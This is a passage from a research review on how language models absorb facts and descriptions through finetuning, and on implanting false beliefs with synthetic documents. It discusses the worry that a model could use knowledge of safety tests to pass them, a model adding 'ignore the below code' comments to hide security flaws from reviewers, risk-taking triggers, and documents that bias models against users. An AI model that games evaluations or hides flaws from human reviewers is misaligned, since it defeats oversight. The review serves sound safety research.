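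Feng and colleagues explain this with three kinds of components. Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights, upstream components query that stored information, and downstream components process what comes out. In the example, the model must use the question to retrieve the stored link between John Doe and Tokyo, then get from Tokyo to Japanese. If pretraining has already built the rest, finetuning needs to supply only the link to Tokyo. A network trained only on biographies has had no chance to learn about cities and languages.

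Where the model stores the fact still matters. Feng and colleagues found that learning can occur in both early and late layers, leading to different forms of generalisation. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which moves selected weights from a finetuned model into the original, also identifies two ways of retrieving a new fact. The model can add the information while it processes the name, or recall it at the last position before the answer. Either can be enough, but sometimes the model needs both.

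These routines work better for some facts than for others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which a model can generalise from, from inert facts, which it can recall but not build on in a given task. Testing whether a simple linear classifier could read a fact from the model's internal state before finetuning predicted this generalisation better than testing whether the model could recall the fact. Pretraining therefore reduces the need to restate facts but doesn't remove it.

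### Practising questions before reading the documents

Facts are rarely presented as bare strings, so it also helps to test pretrained models on ordinary articles in one wording. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. The usual order is to train on all the documents first and then finetune on questions about some of them. The researchers asked whether it would be better to train on the questions before the new documents.

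The test covered 256 articles, and another 1,720, with their questions, were used for practice. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions alone, then new articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
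| Best method with practice before new articles | 48.1% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The second row is evidence that paraphrases are not strictly required, since the models read each article in only one wording and still learned to answer many more questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pretraining on documents and questions had given Llama 2 some skill at extracting facts, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models started from random weights. But the gap between storage and extraction remained large. The 7-billion-parameter model could predict the articles almost perfectly but missed about 70% of the questions.

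Practising on questions alone did not help the smaller model. The best method for that model was to train it first on the practice questions, then on those questions together with the articles that answered them, and finally on the new articles. This seems to teach a model how a longer text can contain the answer to a question. For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* states that "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without naming the film in that sentence. A model that has seen many such sentences alongside questions about who edited a film may be more likely to connect the editor with the title when it reads a new article.

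Practice before the new articles worked better than mixing everything together, although mixing had succeeded in the biography experiments. Practice on articles from other domains also helped with films, but putting the information in the prompt was still much more reliable.

Exact repeats helped here too. At reasonable learning rates, accuracy kept improving as the model came closer to predicting every token of the articles, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding about thorough memorisation. However, this training also made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

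### Which kind of text is easiest to learn from?

If the gap depends on where a fact appears in a text, the format of the text should matter even when the amount of restatement stays the same. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, tested this in more than 4,000 experiments, giving six kinds of test to each of nearly 700 finetuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash.

The researchers varied how many facts a model had to learn (20, 200 or 4,000) and whether these were numbers, categories or emotions. The facts concerned real subjects, invented subjects or a character the model was to play. The training text took the form of question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, encyclopedia-style articles or worked reasoning problems. The researchers used about 10,000 characters of training text for each fact and held the amount of rewriting constant. The experiments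 therefore show how much can still go wrong when there is plenty of text, but they don't test whether one sentence is enough.

The format of the training text, and how closely it matched the test, had a large effect. Question-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning. Articles were among the least effective formats, especially for direct questions. Question-answer pairs worked better than articles even for filling in a missing sentence in an article, so familiarity with the test format can't fully explain their advantage.

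Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble retrieving a fact from the middle of a long document. One of their training articles describes the shrub *Ephedra khinganica* and gives its altitude range and the local rainfall and temperature before saying how many valleys it grows in. A question-answer pair has none of those extra cues, the same advantage that Wu and colleagues' bare strings have over biographies.

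Models had more trouble with numbers than with categories, and often gave a wrong number of about the right size, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text and the number of passes also rose. It made little difference whether a fact concerned the outside world or the model's own character, although the facts about characters always came as role-play.

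Question-answer training worked well except on reasoning, where it clearly fell short. Worked reasoning examples helped more on reasoning tests, but scores stayed fairly low. The test questions were within the model's ability, because the researchers had kept only those it answered correctly five times out of five with the information in its prompt.

### Changing what the model has to predict

Masked diffusion models restore hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. In each training step, the program chooses a share t between 0 and 1 and hides about that share of the tokens. For a text x, with x̃ as its partly hidden version, the loss is

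L = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃)]

where the sum runs over the hidden positions i, and E is the average over random choices of t and of which tokens to hide.

This loss makes it harder for the model to rely on the same shortcut every time. Suppose that a name, four attributes and an employer are one token each, and ignore the words between them. The model has to predict the employer from the name alone when the program hides every token except the name. For a given t, this has probability t⁵(1 − t), which averages 1/42 over all values of t. It would happen about 13 times in 540 readings of a biography, but never in ordinary training on the fixed-order text.

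*Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) compared the two objectives using Llama 3.1 8B, which predicts the next token, and LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model of about the same size. The paper is the later version of *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*. The table shows the results for 100 invented biographies and for 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. Each score is the percentage of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer.

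| Model and text | Biographies, forward | Biographies, reversed | Articles, forward | Articles, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original text | 12% | 0% | 38% | 28% |
| Llama, with same-order paraphrases | 96% | 0% | 69% | 40% |
| LLaDA, original text | 89% | 70% | 91% | 78% |
| LLaDA, with same-order paraphrases | 99% | 86% | 90% | 79% |
| Llama with masked finetuning, original text | 97% | 60% | 98% | 93% |

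In masked finetuning, the prompt contains the document with some words hidden, and the model learns to write out the original. The model is still an ordinary next-token model, so most of the benefit doesn't require a diffusion architecture. For the articles, adding paraphrases to masked finetuning even lowered the forward score, from 98% to 91%.

One wording is enough for good extraction here, but different words are missing each time the model sees the document, so even an exact repeat gives it a new problem to solve. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found a similar advantage in training on limited data. Diffusion models gained almost as much from repeated text as from fresh text for up to 100 passes, compared with about four for next-token models in earlier work.

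Pan and colleagues' results for ordinary finetuning also vary widely between models. On short statements that put an invented person's name before the description, Qwen2.5 7B scored 97% without paraphrases, Llama 3.1 8B scored 37%, and Qwen3 4B scored 14%. On the biographies, Qwen2.5 7B scored 36%. Its high score on the short statements fits the shortcut argument, since the description comes directly after the name. But given the other models' low scores, placing the description right after the name isn't always enough.

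Five paraphrases that kept the sentences in their original order raised Llama's score on the biographies to 96%, while Allen-Zhu and Li's model scored only 41% with five wordings in a fixed order. Pretraining may therefore reduce the need to shuffle sentences as well. The comparison is rough because Pan and colleagues used biographies of 100 people instead of 100,000 and gave credit for partly correct answers.

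### What remains of the paraphrase requirement

The evidence rules out a general rule that every fact needs several wordings. What a model can do after reading a fact in one form depends on its earlier training, on the objective and on the test:

| Model and training | Reworded questions | Reversed questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token model trained from scratch on biographies | About 10% | Fails | Not tested |
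| Pretrained next-token model, ordinary finetuning | From almost 0% to 97% | Near 0% for invented people | Some simple inferences |
| Pretrained next-token model, bare strings and then some questions | About 60% to 90% | 26%, after practice on other reversed facts | 36% when combining two facts |
| Diffusion model or masked finetuning | 66% to 99% | 60% to 97% | Not tested |

The original claim is strongest for next-token models trained on facts in ordinary prose. For these models, paraphrases still reliably make a fact extractable, though varied text about other facts or practice with suitable questions can partly replace them. Reversed questions are harder to improve. Pan and colleagues found that paraphrases of the articles helped much more with these questions when they also changed the order of the information, raising Llama's score to 63% instead of 40%.

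Someone who writes a training document usually can't choose the training objective or the questions in later finetuning. For a common relation such as a birthplace, the rest of the corpus and the developer's post-training will probably supply much of the practice a model needs. An unusual claim may get no such help, in which case the writer would have to provide the variety in the documents.

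## Can a description that was only read change what a model does?

A model that can say which language Pangolin uses has extracted the fact, but it may still reply in English when a prompt asks it to answer as Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues designed their chatbot experiments to test whether a model acts on what it has read. They were concerned that a model might read about a safety evaluation during training and later use that knowledge to pass without being safe. They used invented chatbots to study the same ability in a simple form.

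### Seven chatbots and no examples

Each chatbot has one task. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Kakapo extracts the name from a text, Narwhal labels a text as positive or negative, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The training text described these tasks but included no examples of these seven chatbots doing them. In the test, the prompt gave a chatbot's name and the input it had received, and the model had to write the reply. The score is an average over the seven chatbots, with 100 inputs for each.

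The researchers first finetuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading. The model did better after reading each sentence 300 times (one epoch) than after reading it 1,500 times (five epochs).

They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description. They wrote five versions by hand and had ChatGPT produce more in varied styles, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked that no paraphrase contained an example of the task. After one epoch on this text, the model scored 17%.

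Some versions of the training text also covered three additional chatbots, with 50 demonstrations of each. In these demonstrations, the chatbot first recalled its description and then followed it, so the model could learn that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour. The table shows the scores of the largest GPT-3 model on the original seven:

| Finetuning text | Correct replies |
|---|---|
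| None | 2% |
| Copies of each description | At most 6% |
| Copies, with demonstrations of other chatbots | About 0% |
| Paraphrases of each description | 17% |
| Paraphrases, with demonstrations of other chatbots | 37% |

Demonstrations of other chatbots more than doubled the score, but only when the descriptions varied. The researchers also varied the share of paraphrases while keeping the demonstrations and the dataset size fixed. With just 10% paraphrases, or roughly 30 for every 270 exact copies, the model did significantly better than the untrained one, so a few restatements helped even among many repeats. Accuracy fell only modestly when ordinary web text made up 80% of the finetuning data.

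### Recalling a description and acting on it

Berglund and colleagues also asked the finetuned models what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts that were not in the training data. With enough data, even the smallest GPT-3 model recalled the descriptions about as well as this test could measure, but small models improved much less at acting on them. Larger models needed less data for both, but they too were better at recalling the descriptions than at acting on them.

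The average also hides large differences between tasks. These are the largest GPT-3 model's scores after training on paraphrases and demonstrations of other chatbots:

| Chatbot | Task | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Repeat a fixed phrase | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give an antonym | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Pick out a name | 10% |
| Narwhal | Label a text positive or negative | 10% |
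| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's phrase is part of its description, so a model can pass this task by reciting what it has read. Each of the seven tasks can add up to 14 points to the average, so if Quokka's score was equally high without the demonstrations, it would account for most of the 17% average achieved with paraphrases alone. The scores for Raccoon and Aardvark are better evidence that a model can act on a description, because their answers depend on the input and appear nowhere in the training text. Narwhal's score is far below the roughly 50% expected from random labels, so the model usually can't have answered with a label.

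A model may also fail because it can't do the task, for example because it doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code. To check this, the researchers put the description in the prompt of a model that hadn't been finetuned. Scores were consistently higher than when the model had to rely on training, and the gap was larger for the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters than for the one with 6.7 billion. Larger models may therefore have done better in the main test partly because they are better at the tasks.

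The wording of the test prompt also mattered. The largest model's average ranged from 42%, with the format used in the demonstrations, to 19%, with a prompt written as Python code. The researchers tried to raise scores by starting the prompt with an example of another chatbot following its description, but this reduced the Python score to 5% and another prompt's score from 34% to 8%.

In a harder version, the prompt did not name the chatbot. One set of documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. The test asked for a reply from "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to combine the two facts. The best score was 9%, from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Scores on most tasks were close to zero, but with one prompt format GPT-3 models answered most inputs in German. The score for the German task was zero in the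 table above, where the prompt named Pangolin but used a different format. A model's failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a description had no effect.

### Are paraphrases "necessary and sufficient"?

Berglund and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is "necessary and sufficient" for this kind of reasoning in their setup. "Sufficient" here means enough to beat a 2% baseline, not enough for the model to follow most descriptions. Even with demonstrations, it averaged only 37%. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-3 already knew the tasks from pretraining, so a description of Raccoon only has to connect a name with an existing skill. An unfamiliar behaviour would be a harder test.

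The claim that paraphrases are necessary rests on a comparison between many paraphrases and copies of a single sentence. Some of the paraphrases changed more than the wording. "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" also puts the language before the name, and others added details. The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered. In a separate experiment without paraphrases, GPT-3 could recall descriptions of chatbots, and when two invented news sources disagreed, it usually gave the version from the more reliable one. The claim therefore applies to acting on a description but not to every form of recall.

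The researchers wanted to know what a model could do without writing out its reasoning, because human overseers could read that reasoning and notice that the model was using knowledge of a test. Prompts that sometimes led GPT-3 to reason in writing gave no significant advantage. Current models are much better at reasoning in writing, so the result may not hold for them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison between copies and paraphrases on models from 2026.

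The closest later experiment used programs instead of chatbots. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, finetuned models on short Python functions with invented names. One function, Blaankle, doubles a number and removes any minus sign, so it returns 8 for −4. The first training stage used the code of 100 functions and 30 worked problems for each. The second used only the code of 100 other functions, and the test was to apply this second set to particular numbers.

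The model Qwen3-14B gave the right result 37% of the time for functions it had never seen run. Either stage alone produced little or no success. The researchers found it essential to vary the request that introduced the code, and drew one of 20 wordings at random for each function. But they didn't reword the code itself, which the model read only five times. Once the model had learned from some functions how code relates to results, it didn't need many restatements of the others, much as the celebrities' biographies removed that need for facts about other people.

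These functions were new to the models, but the arithmetic inside them was familiar, so the result only partly answers the objection about familiar tasks. The models learned less from descriptions in ordinary language than from code, and the gap was smaller in larger models. After the first stage, reading one function's code was about as useful as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. The models were still less reliable than when the code was in the prompt.

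Variety alone was not enough in a much larger experiment. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping service in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. A seven-clause charter determines which crew gets each run and never mentions cost. They trained models on 190 million tokens of varied documents about the charter, then on examples that demonstrated only five of the seven clauses.

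On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, made the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents contained demonstrations of these two clauses. When the researchers replaced those demonstrations with the same amount of description, the gain shrank in both models but did not disappear. They trained most versions only once, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

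Baines and colleagues found a less encouraging result with Python 4, an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and there is a third truth value called Perhaps. They trained models on documents describing eight rules, then finetuned them on demonstrations of four. As finetuning continued, the models followed the other four rules less often. Training on demonstrations of some rules can therefore weaken the effect of descriptions of others, although in the chatbot experiments, demonstrations of other chatbots strengthened the effect of descriptions.

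### A head start for later training

A description that rarely changes a model's replies may still affect what it learns next. Berglund and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and the training program strengthens those that earn a high reward. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on paraphrased chatbot descriptions, and a control model on the same text without the descriptions of Pangolin. They then asked both to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward for a reply was

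R = s + 10g

where s, between 0 and 1, measures how positive the reply is, and g is 1 if it is in German and 0 otherwise. The most enthusiastic English review earns 1, while any German reply earns at least 10. The prompts were in English and did not mention German.

The control model learned to write more positive reviews, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. It did not find the bonus for German in any of 50 runs. The model that had read about Pangolin was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward was 9.16.

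Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies that a model produces. If the description makes the model answer in German once in 100 attempts, that reply gets at least ten times the reward of the best English review, and the training program makes replies like it more likely. The control model wrote German so rarely that the program had nothing to strengthen. A score close to zero in the action test can therefore hide an effect that later training makes large. The researchers planted the bonus and matched it to the description, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by chance.

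Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a description also helps a model learn from examples. They finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. One of the chatbots, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained this model and an unmodified GPT-4o on ordinary questions and answers over seven rounds. The share of words in each answer that began with a vowel rose from 30–40% in the first round to more than 90% in the last.

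The model that had read the descriptions took four rounds to reach the point where half the words in its replies began with vowels, while the unmodified model took seven. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such difference. The result suggests that a description can reduce the number of examples a model needs, but it covers only one behaviour. The unmodified model had not been finetuned on any descriptions, and the extra finetuning also made answers shorter, so something other than the content of Axolotl's description may have contributed.

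Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits the observations. Imran and colleagues tested whether the model had inferred that it was being trained to act as Axolotl. It gave this name more often during the early rounds, but less often later, even as its behaviour became more like Axolotl's. They also put example replies in the prompt and asked the model for its name. After German replies, GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% without examples. It identified neither of the other two chatbots this way, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

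Later training can also override a description. Baines and colleagues finetuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two conflicted in the test, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

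Both versions of the model could still recall the charter's clauses and endorsed them about equally in conversation. The gap between recalling a description and acting on it thus appeared again in a far more capable model than GPT-3, though the documents about the charter contained demonstrations as well as descriptions. Written reasoning did not close the gap either. In a related experiment, a Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter while reasoning but then chose the cheaper crew.

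### Adding one direction to the model's activations

How could a sentence about a chatbot affect replies that have no words in common with it? Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose that finetuning can have a very simple effect in some related cases. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers v, known as a steering vector, changes the activations h to

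h′ = h + v

The same v is added whatever the text is about. If v points in a direction the model already uses for a general idea such as caution, it can affect many kinds of answer.

Wang and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the safer of two options in various situations, without labelling the options as safe or risky. The model then described itself as cautious. To find out what had changed, they restricted finetuning to a small addition in a single layer and recorded what it contributed at 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions lay almost exactly along one direction, and the words most closely associated with it included "cautious" and "lowering".

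The researchers also trained steering vectors directly instead of finetuning the model. The vectors worked at least as well as finetuning on the tests of caution and risk, and on two other tasks. In one of those two, the model learned distances from an unnamed "City 12345" to other cities and then had to identify it, with the vector added only at the city's code name. On a task where a trigger in the prompt was supposed to make the model take risks, both methods produced the behaviour, but neither enabled the model to report that it had such a trigger.

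In all of these tasks, the model learns from examples and then has to produce a description, which is the reverse of the chatbot experiments. Wang and colleagues did not test chatbots that the model had only read descriptions of. A vector added to every token could not by itself make one model answer in German as Pangolin and give antonyms as Raccoon. A vector applied only at the name, as with City 12345, could in principle do this by linking "Pangolin" to the model's existing representation of German. The model might still talk about German instead of replying in German, which would fit the gap between recalling a fact and acting on it. This explanation would not account for why 300 paraphrases produce such a link when 300 copies do not.

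## How many documents, and how varied, does it take to implant a false belief?

Pangolin was a new name, so nothing in GPT-3's earlier training contradicted the descriptions in the chatbot experiments. But a false claim about a familiar subject conflicts with what the model has already learned. To implant such a claim, researchers often train the model on thousands of machine-written documents that all present it as true, a method called synthetic document finetuning.

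Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) studied the method at the AI company Anthropic in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They wanted to give models false beliefs for safety research, for example to replace dangerous knowledge with wrong instructions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) then tested how deeply a model holds a belief implanted this way, and which properties of the documents matter, in *Believe It or Not*.

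### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Suppose the false claim is that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers start with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents, and criticises and revises each one.

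Slocum and colleagues usually generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim. Generating them cost about $80 with one small commercial model and $16 with another. They mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used LoRA to finetune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained for chat. Each synthetic document began with a fixed marker that the model received as input but was not trained to predict. Without the web pages and the marker, the finetuned model tended to mention the claim in largely unrelated conversations.

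They implanted 24 false claims, each in a separate copy of the model. Some were about events after the model's training data ended. Others were about earlier events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. A third group were technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last group contradicted basic knowledge, as in the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

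### What counts as believing a claim

Both teams count a model as believing a claim if it consistently acts as though the claim were true. The table shows the main kinds of test, using the claim about cakes as an example.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Direct question | Say how hot the oven should be |
| Comparison | Read both the true and the false account and decide which is right |
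| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Indirect consequence | Describe temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimate | Work out a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment |
| Pressure to recant | Answer after being told that its training included something false, or defend the claim over four turns of debate |

Another language model judged whether each answer better fitted the false account or the true one. Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous answers, so a score of 80% means 80% of the answers the judge could classify. Scores for the most recent events need particular caution because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, so even the untrained model often found the false version more likely.

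Except for the most absurd claims, the trained models generally applied what they had read to practical tasks and to reasoning several steps away from the claim. Telling them that they had just learned something false lowered their scores only slightly. A model merely told to pretend the claim was true also did well on direct questions, but did poorly when researchers asked it to examine its own reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

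A model can still seem to believe a false claim on one test and reject it on another. After training on the claim about gravity, a model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues found a more striking case when they trained a model on the claim that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When told to hide security flaws in its code, the model sometimes added these comments, but it almost never chose the false account when comparing it with the true one.

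The chatbot experiments showed the opposite gap, since GPT-3 could recall descriptions it did not act on. The code example shows that the number of documents a claim needs depends on whether the model is meant to act on the claim or defend it under scrutiny. It doesn't show that training was necessary, because putting the claim in the prompt also led the model to add the comments.

### One to five million tokens

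Slocum and colleagues measured the effect of quantity by training models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 million to 5 million tokens). With 10,000 documents, the more plausible claims already scored highly on direct questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered the true and false answers. Scores for the absurd claims, and for all claims on the comparison test, kept rising with more documents. The researchers tested no quantities between 2,000 and 10,000, so they did not locate the threshold more precisely.

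In this experiment, a larger set of documents also meant more training steps, so the researchers ran another comparison that fixed the number of steps and varied the number of unique documents. With 2,000 documents, a model must train on each one 20 times to get as much training as one pass over 40,000 provides.

The researchers could use substantially fewer unique documents without weakening belief in the more plausible claims, but not in the absurd ones. On the claim about ignored code, the score on direct questions fell from 80% with 40,000 unique documents to 50% with 2,000.

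Much of the effect on plausible claims therefore came from exact repeats. The biography experiments, where repeating a single text 540 times failed, are compatible with this result because even the smaller set here contained 2,000 different texts about one claim. The result suggests that thousands more restatements add little when a claim is plausible.

Repetition helped in other experiments too. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B for more epochs, its scores rose on all their tests of belief. Slocum and colleagues tried the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which allows only a very simple change to each set of weights it modifies. One pass over the 40,000 documents gave much weaker results than with their usual adapter, but ten passes made up most of the difference. The number of documents needed therefore depends on the number of passes and on how much of the model can change during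 training.

### What diversity adds

Slocum and colleagues tested diversity separately from quantity by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and varying the number of prompts used to generate them. At the lowest level, a single prompt produced paraphrases of the universe context. At higher levels, the prompts asked for many types of document and many situations.

More varied documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but they greatly improved its ability to do practical tasks, work out indirect consequences and make rough estimates. Paraphrases were enough for the model to recall a claim but much less effective at getting it to use the claim, as in Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment with invented capitals. In this experiment, the model had 70 billion parameters and the claims contradicted what it had already learned.

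The researchers conclude that diverse documents force a model to integrate the claim with the rest of what it has learned. The diverse documents may instead have helped because a larger set of prompts probably produces texts that spell out more of the claim's consequences, and one of those texts may come close to answering a test question. For example, a training document about burns in commercial bakeries would help with a question about bakery safety. The inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added raised the same problem. But the universe context also included some consequences, which the paraphrases would have repeated, so the diverse documents can't have been the only texts that contained them.

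Wang and colleagues compared 1 million tokens of paraphrased universe contexts with 1 million tokens of varied documents. The two worked about equally well on the comparison test, their strictest measure, in which the model is asked about the claim itself. This is compatible with the large benefit from diversity that Slocum and colleagues found, which was on tasks where the model has to apply the claim without being asked about it.

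Slocum and colleagues also found that documents worked better than plain explanatory text with the same total number of tokens. But the individual explanatory texts were shorter, so length may explain some or all of the difference. Invented conversations in which the assistant stated the false claim worked as well as documents when the model was trained to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is standard practice, was less effective.

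A large set of documents can still lack variety, because the language model writing them tends to reuse the same names and plots. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data, and describes adding a section to the prompt to counter such repetition.

### Consistent documents and credible sources

Slocum and colleagues tested what makes a document effective by having Claude, Anthropic's language model, revise a deliberately poor set of documents with a different goal each time. The original documents sometimes contradicted the universe context, referred to the claim only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief increased substantially when the revisions removed inconsistencies or stated the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

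Wang and colleagues had also concluded that consistency mattered most, but part of their evidence came from a mistake. They first reported that the revision step drastically increased belief. They later discovered that the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, which explained why those drafts were so inconsistent. After they fixed this, revision still helped, but less. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a second round of revision didn't help further and sometimes made the results slightly worse.

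Slocum and colleagues found that the model accepted the claim about equally often whether they rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical terms with everyday language did lower some scores, especially on the comparison test. It is unclear whether this happened because the documents sounded less authoritative, since the comparison test itself uses technical language and the rewriting also made the documents more generic.

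A source's reliability did matter in Berglund and colleagues' experiment with two news sources, possibly because the sources contradicted each other, so the model could use the source to predict which version was right. When synthetic documents all agree, a model can predict the claim equally well whoever makes it.

### Predicting which claims will take hold

The four groups of claims are only a rough guide to difficulty, so Slocum and colleagues looked for a way to measure plausibility before training. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the true and false options. The higher the probability of the false options, the more strongly the model believed the claim after training. Across the 24 claims, this measure had an r² of nearly 0.6 for most tests of belief, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The model's own ratings of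 each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted belief less well.

Among open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false claims stayed level or rose with model size. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of finetuning text. If so, knowing more doesn't by itself protect a model from false documents, although the test covered only six claims.

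### False statements mixed with true ones

Synthetic document finetuning normally presents only the false version of a claim. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied training text that contains both the true and the false version. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, written in several styles and question formats. In some of these statements, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

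To track the change inside a model, they calculated how strongly it preferred the right answer y⁺ to the wrong answer y⁻ after a prompt x:

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

A positive value means that the model considers Paris more probable, and a negative value means that it considers Marseille more probable. The researchers also classified the answers that the models actually wrote:

| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false version |
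|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

The abstract reports more than 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show this only at 90% and above. At lower shares, most of the remaining answers were correct, and the proportion of unclear answers stayed fairly stable across all shares. The models therefore mostly switched from one answer to the other instead of becoming undecided.

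The switch was often sudden. When all the statements were false, the model's preference visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens. That is about 2,000 tokens for each of the 52 facts, far below the 1 million tokens at which Slocum and colleagues began to see belief. But a visible shift in preference is a much lower standard than holding a belief under questioning. The training text also contained only the test facts, in many of the same question formats, and each falsehood required the model to change only a short answer.

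Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that well-known facts are the hardest to overwrite. However, they measured the shift using the probabilities of two short answers, which may not reflect how strongly the model's other knowledge depends on the fact.

### A belief about people at 1% of the training text

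A claim about people's motives is vaguer than a claim about gravity, and a model may be less likely to reject it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) finetuned Qwen3-32B on documents about why people use AI assistants. They wrote four matched sets of 12,358 training documents each, all from the same 1,625 scenarios. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. The other two described users pursuing legitimate self-interest and users simply getting a task done.

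The documents changed the models' behavior as well as their statements. The model trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the others did so for at most 2%. In a trust game, the model had $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received three times that amount and could return a share. After seeing ten exchanges with low returns, the model sent an average of $0.08 when a person decided how much to return and $7.19 when a random device did.

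Some of the training documents described how AI assistants act, which might itself have affected the model's behaviour. The researchers therefore generated a second set about exploitative users, without explicit descriptions of the assistant's character or conduct. The model trained on this set also accepted the claim about users and showed little trust in people generally, although it made some different choices in the trust game. Descriptions of a group can change how a model treats people in that group, even when the documents contain no instructions for responding to them.

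Kumar and colleagues then kept the total amount of training fixed and replaced most of the documents with web text. With web text alone, the model endorsed the claims about exploitative users 13.3% of the time. When the documents made up 1% of the tokens, it endorsed the claims 64.4% of the time with either document set. At 1%, a training run as long as one pass over the full set would contain about 124 documents' worth of text from the set, and a longer run would contain proportionally more.

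This is a much smaller share than Slocum and colleagues used, but endorsing a statement is an easier test than defending it in a debate. Behaviour also tracked the share less closely than stated belief did. At 1%, the models trained on the two sets endorsed the claims equally often, yet in the trust game they sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 and $5.41 on average. So a share large enough to produce a stated belief doesn't determine how much behaviour will change.

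### A few hundred documents per fact

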